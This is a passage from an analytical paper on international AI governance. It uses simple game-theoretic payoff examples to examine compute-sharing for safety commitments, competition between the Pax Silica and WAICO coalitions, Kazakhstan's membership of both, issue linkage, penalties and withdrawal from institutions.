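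8. Urgent safety warnings and basic training remain open to every state.

If the supplying government decided which countries met the standard, it would be tempted to reward allies. If the members voted, they could bargain with applicants for concessions, as WTO members do. A technical panel is less exposed to both problems, and instructing it to consider only the standard keeps members from adding human rights or trade disputes to the test. Suppliers may dislike giving up the decision, especially if the panel certifies a country they distrust. They could keep a right to refuse on national security grounds, but each refusal would make other states less sure that meeting the standard is enough.

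A supplier that delivers first may wait years for the other side to act, while a state that has to pass laws, hire inspectors and open its data centres before it receives anything risks the supplier not delivering. Granting a provisional quarter of the allocation divides the risk between them. If a full allocation is worth 5 to state X over three years, a quarter of it for eighteen months is worth about 0.6. X gets some evidence that the supplier will deliver, and if X leaves without carrying out its plan, the supplier has given away an eighth of the full amount.

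States that already use the compute would be worse off under the clause than they are now, even if new applicants would gain, and they may have a vote on whether to adopt it. A permanent exemption would win their support, but it would also reward countries for getting access before the rules applied. A two-year exemption would give them enough time to set up a small regulator. The clause cannot restrict compute that a state gets through a bilateral deal.

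Partial compliance should earn some reward, but less than a proportional share. Suppose X can meet four-fifths of the duties at a cost of 1.5, and the last fifth, which involves opening a sensitive data centre, would cost another 1.5.

| What partial compliance earns | X's result if it stops at four-fifths | X's result if it complies fully |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths of the compute | 4 − 1.5 = +2.5 | 5 − 3 = +2 |
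| Half of the compute | 2.5 − 1.5 = +1 | 5 − 3 = +2 |
| Nothing | 0 − 1.5 = −1.5 | 5 − 3 = +2 |

A proportional share would lead X to stop short of full compliance. The other two rules would both lead it to comply fully, but they differ for a state that loses 4 by taking on the last fifth of the duties. Full compliance would leave that state at 5 − 5.5 = −0.5, so it would not join under an all-or-nothing rule. If it could get half the compute for accepting most of the duties, it would accept them and end up at 2.5 − 1.5 = +1. The annex has to put the duties that matter most for safety in the core, or states will get their compute by accepting only the easier ones.

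Appeals protect states from a mistaken or biased panel, but they also let a state that is breaking the rules delay the consequences. Continued access during an appeal makes states more willing to rely on the compute, and the ninety-day limit keeps the delay short. The charter should also let a neutral official appoint the arbitrators if members cannot agree. Otherwise one government could disable the appeals process by blocking every appointment, as the United States has done with the WTO's Appellate Body.

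The sentence requiring suppliers to hold certificates would be the hardest to get adopted. Without it, the clause would require countries that train no frontier models to accept inspections from countries that do, and the NPT's members have resented a similar inequality for more than fifty years. But the requirement would also prevent the United States from supplying the shared compute until it had accepted the Safety Agreement. If the Senate refused, the compute body would lose its largest likely supplier, and smaller suppliers would have much less to offer other states in return for restraint. Founders who doubted that the Senate would agree could give suppliers several years to obtain certificates. Sharing could begin in the meantime, but other states would have to trust the United States to meet the deadline.

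## Competing with a rival institution for members

A body that shares compute can insist on a safety certificate only if states cannot get similar benefits elsewhere on easier terms. If a rival institution offers benefits without obligations, the founders of the stricter body can improve their offer, relax their rules, or forbid members from joining the rival. In 2026, American officials considered the last option after Kazakhstan joined both Pax Silica and WAICO.

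### How the contest developed

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, calling it "a positive-sum partnership" and "not about isolating others" in a statement quoted by LatestLY, an Indian news site. Helberg was more combative the following month, saying in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, that American-led systems had to become "the global default" and that opponents were using other countries' dependence on them as a leash.

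Qatar and the Emirates were the first to join after the launch. India signed in February 2026, on the last day of an AI summit it was hosting. Bhandari (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, had not expected India to join so soon, since it had taken no part in the December meeting. The coalition had 21 members by its second summit on 25 June, counting the EU as one, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026).

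| Date | Pax Silica signatories | WAICO signatories |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 7 | Not yet founded |
| January 2026 | 9 | Not yet founded |
| June 2026 | 21 | Not yet founded |
| July 2026 | Italy joins | 29 |
| August 2026 | 25 | 38 |
| October to November 2026 | 25 | 38 |

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. This matches the figure of 25 if Taiwan takes part but hasn't signed.

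WAICO started later and grew faster. *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing the South China Morning Post, that it gained nine members in its first month. The Chinese Foreign Ministry still gave the same total in November, so WAICO apparently gained no members in the next three months.

Membership stopped growing around the time US intentions became public. On 14 August, Reuters reported in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 governments that had signed its AI Opportunity Statement. Officials wrote in the draft that joining Pax Silica was a commitment and "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. They did not name China, but one official told Reuters that the point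 was "you can't have it both ways". The threat may have deterred new members, but it is also possible that the most willing states had already joined or that the ministry was repeating an old figure.

The officials were asking for more than governments had agreed to. Pax Silica is non-binding, and in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, Stanciuc (2026) saw the letter as an attempt to make up for that. At least ten of the 35 governments had not joined Pax Silica, so the United States could not expel them from it.

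The State Department had still not sent the letter by 9 November, according to Alekeyev (2026) in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, an opinion piece in The Astana Times. But the leaked draft can still have some effect, because governments considering WAICO now know how Washington might react. The leak also spared the United States from having to carry out the threat.

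China's legislature voted to ratify the WAICO agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first country to ratify it (Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). The other signatories were not yet bound by the treaty, so they could still leave without having to withdraw from it.

Later in November, ten Pax Silica members, including the United States and India, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology (Maxwell, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*, 2026; Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did fourteen other Pax Silica signatories, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, so its absence is not evidence of punishment.

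The Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily took the declaration as proof that the coalition was closed. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the coalition "an exclusive small circle" that was blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

### Who joined WAICO

In June 2026, Guey and colleagues predicted that WAICO would draw mainly on developing countries outside the Western-led bodies. Most of the founding signatories known so far fit that description, but Xinhua also listed Russia, which is not usually considered a developing country, and Kazakhstan belongs to Pax Silica.

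They also expected little overlap with GPAI. Brazil, whose minister attended the signing, belongs to both. It is one of GPAI's six members outside the OECD, and these six are the most likely to be open to both sides. Three of the other five, Argentina, India and Singapore, have joined Pax Silica.

Their third prediction, that WAICO would set no political condition on entry, has held up so far. WAICO accepted Kazakhstan three weeks after the country joined the American coalition, and China has invited more countries to join WAICO. Neither fact shows how WAICO would treat an applicant that China opposed, such as one that recognised Taiwan.

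The memberships of WAICO and Pax Silica overlap less than they would by chance. If WAICO's 38 members were a random selection of the UN's 193 states, about five of Pax Silica's 24 countries would be among them, but only Kazakhstan is known to be. Since nobody had announced a rule against joining both, countries had largely sorted themselves by existing ties. An exclusivity rule would therefore force few countries to give up a membership and would mainly affect those still deciding.

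### When a state has to choose

State X, from the earlier example, gains 2 by accepting a bundle of benefits worth 5 and safety rules that reduce its payoff by 3. Now suppose a rival institution makes X an offer with no obligations, and the value of each offer does not depend on whether X accepts the other.

| Value of the rival's offer | Result if X may accept both | Result if X must choose |
|---|---|---|
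| 3 | 2 + 3 = 5, and X joins both | 3, and X joins only the rival |
| 1 | 2 + 1 = 3, and X joins both | 2, and X joins only the stricter body |

If X may join both bodies, it joins the stricter one whatever the rival offers. If it has to choose, it joins the stricter one only when the rival offers less than 2. Exclusivity cannot help the stricter body recruit X, because it does not make the bundle more attractive to X. It is useful only if the provider gains by keeping X out of the rival.

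Whether the provider gains from insisting on exclusivity depends on how much harm X could do by belonging to both institutions. The provider gives up 3 to supply X's benefits and values X's restraint at 4, so it gains 1. Suppose dual membership also harms the provider by h, perhaps by exposing its technology to the rival. The provider then gets 1 − h if it allows X to join both. If it insists on exclusivity and the rival offers 1, X stays and the provider gets 1, so exclusivity is better if dual membership does any harm. If the rival offers 3, X leaves and the provider gets nothing, so exclusivity is better only if h is greater than 1, meaning that the harm exceeds the provider's gain from X's membership.

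The provider could instead try to offer X more than the rival does. Because X counts the safety rules as a loss of 3, the provider needs benefits worth 6 to match a rival's offer of 3 with no rules. Raising its benefits from 5 to 6 would use up the provider's whole gain. Halving the rules would keep X, which would then get 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, but the provider would do even worse if its gain from X's restraint also halved, because it would give up 3 to gain 2. Competition for members therefore puts pressure on safety rules even if neither side wants them weakened.

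Whoever sets an institution's membership terms should estimate the rival's offer to each important state before announcing a rule against joining both, because the rule will keep some states and lose others. Japan, with its close ties to the United States, would give up little by forgoing WAICO, while Indonesia might give up a good deal. They should also announce the rule before states join the rival, because a state that has already joined would have to give up benefits and offend its partners, rather than just lose an option. The body with fewer obligations usually gains by letting its members belong to both, since joining it requires little of them. China's welcome to all countries may be sincere, but by this reasoning it is also in China's interest.

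The rival's offer can also change. Reuters reported in August that China was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models. If China did so, WAICO's members might expect less from it, and the United States could insist on exclusivity with less risk. A new Chinese offer of compute would have the opposite effect.

Membership of Pax Silica can be a burden even without legal duties. Maxwell reported that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against a planned Pax Silica technology hub about the size of 3,000 football fields. A government facing such opposition could find even a modest offer from WAICO more attractive.

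### Kazakhstan in both camps

Kazakhstan signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. Its AI plans depend on both the United States and China. According to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200 chips, and it had to wait for an American export licence to launch the first. In June, Kazakhstan signed agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site meant to hold 100,000 advanced chips at a planned cost of $10 billion. Two of its main language models are built on Meta's open models.

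The benefits China supplies are harder to measure. The Chinese company 01.AI helped develop AlemLLM, a Kazakh model, and Haidar (2026) notes in *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* that China is a neighbour and one of Kazakhstan's leading trading partners. China also offered status. The day after the WAICO signing, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev sat beside Xi at the AI conference in Shanghai and spoke second, ahead of two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General.

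| | United States and Pax Silica | China and WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| From the institution | Shared investment opportunities | Founding membership and promised help with AI capacity |
| From companies and bilateral ties | Chips, a large data-centre project, cloud services and open models | Open models, work on AlemLLM and trade with a neighbour |
| What Kazakhstan offers | Uranium, other minerals and a first member in Central Asia | A founding signature and a prominent Central Asian partner |

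Most of the valuable items are in the middle row, and Kazakhstan does not get them by being a member of either institution. Kazakhstan would lose some investment opportunities if it were expelled from Pax Silica, but expulsion would not by itself cancel the Firebird project or stop chip exports. The United States would have much more leverage if it made export licences depend on leaving WAICO. Reuters did not report any such threat in the draft letter.

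Kazakhstan's own leverage comes mainly from what it mines. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026), it produced about 40 percent of the world's mined uranium in 2025. That year it also supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American reactor operators, second only to Canada. It also produces copper, titanium, beryllium and tantalum. A mining group plans to make 15 tonnes a year of gallium, a metal that is used in some chips and whose supply China has dominated.

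This leverage is limited because Kazakhstan sells uranium under commercial contracts and would lose revenue if it withheld any, and the gallium plant does not exist yet. But one of Pax Silica's purposes is to reduce dependence on Chinese minerals, so expelling a large alternative supplier would hurt the coalition. Kazakhstan may reasonably doubt that Washington would expel it.

Kazakhstan has not answered the draft letter in public. Its embassy in Washington did not respond to Reuters, and Alekeyev found no official comment by November. He thinks the government is managing the conflict by offering the United States support for voluntary AI safety rules and a place to promote them, while offering China participation in a new institution. Tokayev has offered to host WAICO's first meeting. On 6 November, he and the king of Jordan also hosted a meeting on AI security in Kazakhstan, under a forum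 that Jordan had started.

The political scientist Zamir Karazhanov told Haidar that Kazakhstan was unlikely to abandon AI cooperation with China, though much would depend on how far Washington went. Even if Kazakhstan left WAICO, it could keep using Chinese models and working with Chinese companies, so demanding exclusivity might achieve less than its supporters hope. Kazakhstan can also postpone the choice by delaying ratification of the WAICO agreement, which would give the United States a partial concession without an open break with China.

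Few other countries could copy this approach. Laos, for example, has neither Kazakhstan's uranium nor a large American data-centre project. Kazakhstan's success has also depended so far on American restraint, which could end once the State Department settles its policy.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The United States has tried before to keep its partners out of a Chinese-led institution. In 2013 Xi Jinping proposed an Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) to finance projects such as roads and power stations. American officials questioned whether it would meet proper lending standards and urged allies to stay out. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join. Germany, France and Italy followed within a week, and Australia and South Korea by the end of the month. The United States and Japan were not among the bank's 57 founding members.

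Julia Morse and Robert Keohane argue in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014) that states unhappy with an institution they cannot change from inside may turn to another one if they have a credible alternative. They can move the issue to an existing body, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting, or set up a new one, which they call competitive regime creation. Germany and its partners created a new body in 2009, the International Renewable Energy Agency, because they thought the older International Energy Agency neglected renewables.

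The AIIB fits this account well. Governments had agreed in 2010 to give China and other emerging economies more votes in the International Monetary Fund, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. WAICO fits less well. The values tests of some Western-led bodies limited China's options, but China has a strong position in the UN, where it could have pursued many of the same aims. WAICO was also not a response to Pax Silica, since Li Qiang announced WAICO five months before the US launched Pax Silica.

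American pressure on allies not to join the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) failed in 2015 largely because they could join without losing their places in the World Bank or facing a US penalty. The AIIB's charter even required members to belong to either the World Bank or the Asian Development Bank, so exclusive membership would have been impossible. Once Britain had announced that it would join, other allies could do so without being the first to defy Washington.

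Supporters of overlap can point out that the AIIB later financed projects jointly with the World Bank and adopted environmental and social standards similar to those of older lenders. European governments had said they would press for high standards as members. But China also wanted a good credit rating and international respect, so the bank might have adopted those standards even if the European governments had not joined.

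The development bank precedent is weaker for AI because a bank's members do not have to share sensitive technology. A state can borrow from two rival banks without endangering either, but a state with American chips and Chinese partners might expose one side's technology to the other. None of Pax Silica's founders has joined WAICO so far, so there is no equivalent of Britain's decision to join the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.

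### Alignment clauses in trade agreements

The United States has had more success writing limits on relations with rivals into trade agreements. Its agreement with Mexico and Canada took effect in 2020. If one member concludes a free-trade agreement with a "non-market country", a term aimed mainly at China, the others can end the three-way agreement on six months' notice. Mexico and Canada had a lot to lose, because most of their exports go to the United States.

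Malaysia accepted broader terms in October 2025. If the United States restricts imports from a third country on economic or national security grounds, Malaysia must adopt a measure with equivalent effect to address a shared concern, or agree a timetable for doing so. Malaysia must also consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that jeopardises essential American interests. If Malaysia signs a new free-trade or preferential agreement that jeopardises those interests and consultations fail, the United States may terminate the deal and restore its earlier, higher tariff. In November, China told Malaysia that it had serious concerns about the deal with the United States.

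These clauses improve on the draft letter. Malaysia knew the terms before it signed, while Pax Silica's members would learn theirs afterwards. The termination clause covers particular kinds of agreement and provides for talks before any penalty, whereas nobody has defined a "duplicative initiative". An exclusivity rule for an AI institution should at least name the conduct or memberships it forbids and give a state a chance to respond before any penalty.

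The Malaysian clause would probably not cover WAICO, which is neither a trade agreement nor known to offer special market access. The clause is also vague, so the two governments may disagree about which concerns they share and which American interests are essential. Vagueness gives the stronger side flexibility, but the weaker side cannot tell what it may safely do, so it may refuse to sign or turn down harmless offers from others.

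The penalty was less secure than Malaysia could have known, because in February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law used to impose the earlier tariffs did not authorise them. The US government could look for another legal basis, but a penalty that depends on one contested power may disappear while the obligation it was meant to enforce remains.

### The case for exclusivity

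Supporters of exclusivity base their case on trust. The American official who spoke to Reuters doubted that a country could be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an organisation that China had designed to promote another. In the declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, governments recalled President Trump's call for alliances that promote "the adoption of trusted technology". On this view, partners need to know before a crisis which side a member will take, and they cannot know this if the member keeps both options open.

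The second argument is about security. Pax Silica's members plan to coordinate export controls and protect technology and infrastructure from outside control, but a single member that lets restricted chips or designs through can undo the work of the rest. Helberg's worry about dependence supports this argument, because a member that relies on Chinese AI might agree if China asked it for a favour.

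Third, members who accept costs for the coalition do not want others to share the benefits without also accepting the costs. A Dutch company that gives up sales to China has reason to resent a member that attracts American investment while still dealing freely with both sides. Exclusivity would also deny China minerals and partners, which Reuters described as an American aim.

The security argument is the strongest, but the risk comes from what members do with technology, and WAICO membership is at best a rough sign of it. A state could stay out of WAICO and still let Chinese companies use its data centres, or belong to WAICO and keep American chips under strict control. The free-riding argument has a similar weakness, because whether a state is a free-rider depends on whether it meets its obligations, not on how many bodies it belongs to.

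### The case for overlap

China presents free choice as a matter of sovereignty. According to Stanciuc, China wrote in a paper submitted to a UN meeting in July 2026 that countries "have the right to independently choose their paths" of technological development. Kazakhstan defends its position by citing its long-standing "multi-vector" foreign policy, which means that it maintains practical relations with competing powers and does not align exclusively with any of them. For a country between Russia and China, this is also a way to avoid depending on either.

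The practical argument is that more states will accept useful obligations if they do not have to give up something else. In the example, X accepts the safety rules if it can also take a rival offer of 3, but abandons them if it has to choose. Safety rules in fifty states, some with Chinese partners, might do more good than the same rules in thirty. The argument is less persuasive for Pax Silica in its current form, because its members have few safety obligations that would be lost if they left.

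States that belong to both groups could also carry warnings and proposals between them. This could matter after an AI accident, when officials in Washington and Beijing might need to establish quickly what happened. Kazakhstan has presented itself as a place for such discussions, but nobody has shown that its dual membership has helped the United States and China agree on anything. The two countries can also communicate directly through embassies and other channels.

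Admitting a rival's partners may also draw them away from it, and there is some historical support for this. The GATT admitted Poland and Romania partly to draw them away from the Soviet bloc, and Romania also joined the International Monetary Fund in 1972 while still a member of the bloc's economic organisation. An exclusivity rule would have kept both countries out. But Moscow tolerated these overlapping memberships, and China might not if it thought Pax Silica was drawing its partners away.

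Exclusivity may also conflict with members' reasons for joining. The European Commission said it signed because of the need for secure supply chains, better coordination and new opportunities for European business. A rule that made Pax Silica mainly a commitment against China would change what governments that signed for those reasons had agreed to.

### Narrower rules

Founders worried about technology leaks can restrict the conduct that causes them while leaving members free to join rival institutions. The Times of Central Asia suggests starting with what Kazakhstan has agreed to do through WAICO and whether those commitments affect particular Pax Silica projects. A general rule based on this approach would require members to disclose their obligations to other AI bodies, and partners could exclude a member from a project if they found a conflict.

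In the example, suppose the rival's offer of 3 includes a joint data centre worth 1 to X, and only the data centre endangers the provider's technology. The provider could forbid the data centre and allow the rest. X would then get 2 from the bundle and 2 from the rival, which is more than the 3 it would get from the rival alone. X therefore stays, and the provider keeps its gain of 1 without suffering the harm.

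Tiers can achieve something similar. The San Francisco Declaration has created a smaller group within Pax Silica for work on sensitive technology, and the coalition could require exclusivity there while leaving other members free to join WAICO. A state in the outer tier would lose access to the most sensitive projects but keep its investment opportunities. This would suit Kazakhstan, because the coalition cares more about getting its minerals than about giving it access to chip designs. It would work less well for a state such as the Emirates, which is already in the smaller group and hosts large numbers of American chips. If the Emirates joined WAICO, the coalition would have to either waive its rule or exclude one of its most important members from the smaller group.

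Rules about conduct are harder to enforce than rules about membership, because finding out who uses a data centre takes inspectors, records and the cooperation of private companies. Governments that cannot get those inspections will therefore still be tempted to ban members from joining the rival institution. But if a state holds little sensitive technology, inspections would be simple and dual membership would do little harm, so a ban would probably hurt the coalition more than it helped.

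## Keeping members after they join

After joining an institution, a state may take the benefits and still break the rules. Whoever provides the benefits may also stop delivering them once other states have closed a laboratory or let inspectors into their data centres. Both problems arose during North Korea's membership of the NPT, when it separated plutonium and never received the reactors it had been promised.

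### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose state X and the provider repeat their earlier exchange every year. X gives up 3 to get 5, and the provider gives up 3 to get 4. X can cheat by ignoring the rules for a year while still taking the benefits, which saves it 3. If the provider then ends the arrangement, X loses its net gain of 2 in every later year.

Let d be the discount factor, the value today of one unit a year from now. It is lower if a government is impatient or doubts that the arrangement will last. Losing one unit in every future year costs d + d² + d³ and so on, which adds up to d/(1 − d). A state therefore keeps its promise if

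one-off gain from cheating ≤ d/(1 − d) × yearly gain from cooperation

When d is 0.5, the fraction equals 1. X would gain 3 by cheating and lose only 2, so it cheats. The provider would save 3 by withholding a year's benefits and lose only its net gain of 1, so it defaults too. Both would sign this agreement and then break it. X would keep its promise if d were at least 0.6, but the provider would do so only if d were at least 0.75, so the provider's promise is less reliable.

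Staged delivery reduces what either side can gain before the other responds. If the provider supplies compute one quarter at a time and inspectors report every quarter, cheating gains either side 0.75 instead of 3. A yearly d of 0.5 equals about 0.84 a quarter, so d/(1 − d) is about 5.3. X would lose 0.5 × 5.3 = 2.6 by cheating and the provider would lose 0.25 × 5.3 = 1.3. Both losses exceed the gain, so both sides keep their promises.

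This works only for contributions that come in small pieces and that the other side can check quickly. A state can pause large training runs for three months at a time, and a provider can switch off hosted compute. But a developer that has shown inspectors how it trains its models cannot take that knowledge back.

When concessions come all at once, each side can put something valuable in escrow with a neutral party, which gives it to the other side if the depositor breaks its promise. In the yearly version of the example, deposits of 1 from X and 2 from the provider would remove the temptation to cheat. A poor state may have nothing to deposit, so the provider could instead delay part of the state's benefits until the state has complied for several years. But the provider would then save more by defaulting, so the neutral party should hold the delayed benefits as well. Neither government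 should be able to seize the deposits, so money in an American bank would be a poor guarantee against an American default.

### Is a promise of chips credible?

A government considering an American offer of chips can look at how long earlier American policies lasted. The January 2025 rule that sorted countries into tiers let governments in the middle tier raise their chip limits by aligning their security and export rules with those of the United States. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) objected that the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status" and promised a replacement.

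The formal repeal took another eighteen months. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of the tier system but added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The stated reason for the new requirements was the risk of diversion, and qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt.

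The same rule restricts chips for data centres in any country that rent out computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule addresses the cloud loophole that had weakened earlier chip controls, but it changes the terms for data centres that had already bought their chips.

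Singapore had joined Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on sensitive technology that same month. Malaysia had agreed a year earlier to match some American trade restrictions. Both countries were still put on the list. Singapore's government responded that the country was "a trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with American officials (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*).

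The United States does not appear to have broken a promise to either country. Pax Silica's declaration does not guarantee chips without a licence, and the Commerce Department may grant the licences. A provider also needs some freedom to act when chips reach buyers it meant to exclude. But the episode shows that political alignment offers little protection against a change in export rules. This change took effect on the day it was published, before the public could comment.

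Suppose a government will change its laws in return for chips only if it sees at least a 60 percent chance of delivery. It thinks the terms of a chip deal have an 80 percent chance of surviving each year, which gives them a 51 percent chance of surviving three years. The government would therefore refuse to change its laws now for chips in three years.

A law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse than a department's rule, and a contract could require compensation if deliveries stopped. Early delivery would be more convincing than either, but it would leave the provider with less to withhold. Washington could also offer to exempt the five countries from the new licence requirements in return for joining a safety body, though they might see that as coercion.

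### Using one agreement to enforce another

States can also raise the penalty for cheating by linking agreements. A state may keep AI commitments it would otherwise break if breaking them also means losing a valuable trade agreement. The table applies the condition above with d = 0.5, so cooperation holds when the one-off gain from cheating is no more than the yearly gain from cooperating.

| Agreement | Gain from cheating | Yearly gain from cooperation | Result |
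|---|---|---|---|
| Trade alone | 1 | 4 | Holds |
| AI alone | 5 | 3 | Fails |
| Trade and AI linked | 6 | 7 | Both hold |
| Linked, with trade worth only 2 | 6 | 5 | Both fail |

The gains from cheating add up because a state that expects to lose both agreements for cheating on either has no reason to cheat on only one. In the third row, the loss from ending the trade agreement exceeds the gain from cheating on it by 3, which covers the shortfall of 2 in AI. In the last row, the difference is only 1, which is too small to cover the AI shortfall. The trade agreement would hold on its own, since the gain from cheating on it (1) is less than the loss (2), but it fails when linked to AI.

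The outcome also depends on d. With the original values, a trade agreement alone holds if d is at least 0.2, an AI agreement alone if d is at least 0.63, and the linked agreement if d is at least 0.46. Linkage therefore makes AI cooperation possible when d is between 0.46 and 0.63, but destroys trade cooperation when d is between 0.2 and 0.46.

Limão (2002), in *Trade Policy, Cross-border Externalities and Lobbies*, treats d, the weight a government gives to next year's gains, as its patience multiplied by the chance that the arrangement continues. A government that discounts next year's gains by a tenth and thinks the arrangement has a 55 percent chance of continuing has a d of about 0.5. If an approaching election lowers that chance to 50 percent, d falls to 0.45 and the linked agreement fails.

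In Limão's model, linkage never makes the members worse off overall, because governments can adjust what they promise. In the case shown in the last row of the table, they could weaken the AI commitments until cheating brought no gain, or drop those commitments and keep the trade agreement. The collapse happens only if the linked treaty fixes both sets of commitments and does not let governments change one without ending the other.

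As described so far, linkage only moves spare enforcement from trade to AI. Spagnolo (1999), in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*, found that linkage does no more than this when the issues are separable. Linkage creates additional enforcement when the issues are substitutes and weakens enforcement when they are complements.

The two cloud-computing offers from earlier, worth 5 each but only 7 together, are substitutes. A member that loses one still has the other, so its benefit falls by only 2. If each agreement punishes cheating separately, the member risks losing only 2 each time, but if cheating on either leads to expulsion from both, it risks losing all 7. Training and compute would be complements if they were worth 1 each on their own but 5 together. Losing either one would then reduce the member's benefit by 4, and losing both would reduce it by only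 5. Linking them would replace two separate threats of 4 with a single threat of 5 that has to deter cheating on both.

Overlap between two bodies therefore makes the second less attractive to join, but it also makes expulsion from both a stronger threat to states that have joined.

Limão examined trade and pollution. When the two policies were independent and tariff promises were easier to enforce, linking them produced stricter pollution rules but higher tariffs. He cites a laboratory experiment by Phillips and Mason (1992) with a similar result, in which contact across two markets increased cooperation in one and reduced it in the other. Linkage improved both policies in his model only if pollution crossed borders, governments cared enough about it, and industries competing with imports were not too powerful. (He calls this favourable case "complements", but he is describing the policies,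 whereas Spagnolo is describing the gains.)

If AI resembles pollution in this respect, it meets the condition about borders more clearly than the other two conditions. An accident or a stolen model could harm many countries, but some governments may care little about that risk, and AI companies can have a lot of influence in their home countries. A designer should therefore expect that using trade to enforce AI safety will somewhat reduce cooperation on trade.

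### Keeping a failure from spreading

A linked agreement can also break down by mistake. If inspectors wrongly conclude that a member has broken the AI rules, full punishment would end its trade agreement too, which would hurt both the member and its trading partners.

Members can limit the damage by threatening to withdraw only as much as they need to deter cheating. In the first linked example, AI cooperation falls short by 2 and trade is worth 4 a year, so threatening to withdraw half of the trade benefits for a breach of the AI rules is just enough. A state that cheated on AI would gain 5 and lose 5 (3 from AI cooperation and 2 from trade). If AI cooperation broke down anyway, members would keep half of the trade benefits.

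Linked penalties can also work against a powerful member. In a dispute over the EU's banana imports, the WTO authorised Ecuador to suspend some of its intellectual property obligations towards the EU. Ecuadorian tariffs on European goods would have put little pressure on such a large economy. Ecuador settled the dispute in 2001 without using the permission, so it is unclear how much the threat contributed. An AI charter could similarly let recipients suspend some duties, such as supplying minerals or opening less sensitive facilities, if the provider stopped delivering compute.

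### Why heavier penalties keep states out

Even an honest state has reason to fear a heavy penalty, because inspectors might punish it by mistake or one of its own companies might break the rules without its knowledge.

Suppose a cheater faces a penalty F with probability p, and an honest member faces it with probability h. Leave later years aside for simplicity. X gets 2 − hF if it follows the rules, 5 − pF if it cheats, and 0 if it stays out. It will join and comply only if

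(p − h)F ≥ 3 and hF ≤ 2

| Chance of punishing a cheater | Chance of punishing an honest member | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest state would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 7.5 | 20 |
| 80% | 10% | 4.3 | 20 |
| 50% | 30% | 15 | 6.7 |

Better detection allows a lighter penalty. In the last row, inspectors make so many mistakes that no penalty works, because any penalty heavy enough to deter cheating would also keep honest states out.

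AI inspections that rely on model tests could lead to false accusations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which a network of AI safety institutes could order developers to pause. It also notes that small changes to test prompts can substantially change the results, and that nobody yet knows how to make such tests reliable and comprehensive. Counting chips or checking whether a regulator exists should produce fewer false accusations, but would reveal less about how dangerous a model is.

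Graduated penalties give inspectors a chance to correct mistakes. A body could first warn a member, then withhold new computing capacity, then reduce existing access, and suspend the member only after a second inspection. If the second inspection were independent of the first and just as accurate, the chances in the last row of the table would fall to 25 percent for a cheater and 9 percent for an honest member. A penalty of 20 would then deter cheating and be acceptable to an honest state. The improvement would disappear if both inspections relied on the same faulty test.

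Members must also be able to collect the penalty. With d = 0.5, X's future membership is worth only 2 to it, so it would leave rather than pay a penalty of 4.3. Escrow deposits and strict exit terms would discourage leaving, but they would also make joining riskier.

### When members leave

States rarely leave international organisations. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from 1914 to 2022, or between three and four a year across all countries and organisations. By some calculations, states carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. About half of those that do leave return later.

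Withdrawal is often a way to bargain. In 2018 the United States announced it would leave the Universal Postal Union, negotiated lower costs, and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of other members, or when they were losing power and expected to bargain from a weaker position later.

Strict enforcement did not make withdrawal more likely. This is encouraging for anyone who wants strong penalties, but states that dislike strict enforcement may never join the bodies that practise it, so it could reduce membership without causing withdrawals. The data also cover only treaty-based organisations with a secretariat and regular meetings. A government can abandon a looser arrangement, such as the Paris Call, by ignoring it.

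One state's exit usually does not lead to others, but the risk is higher when a powerful state leaves. Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, and eight more countries had left by 2017. They may have been following Britain or shared its complaints. Most organisations survive withdrawals, although von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that the loss of founding members makes collapse more likely. An AI body that the United States had founded and supplied with compute would be especially vulnerable, because an American exit would remove a powerful founder and most of the benefits of membership at once.

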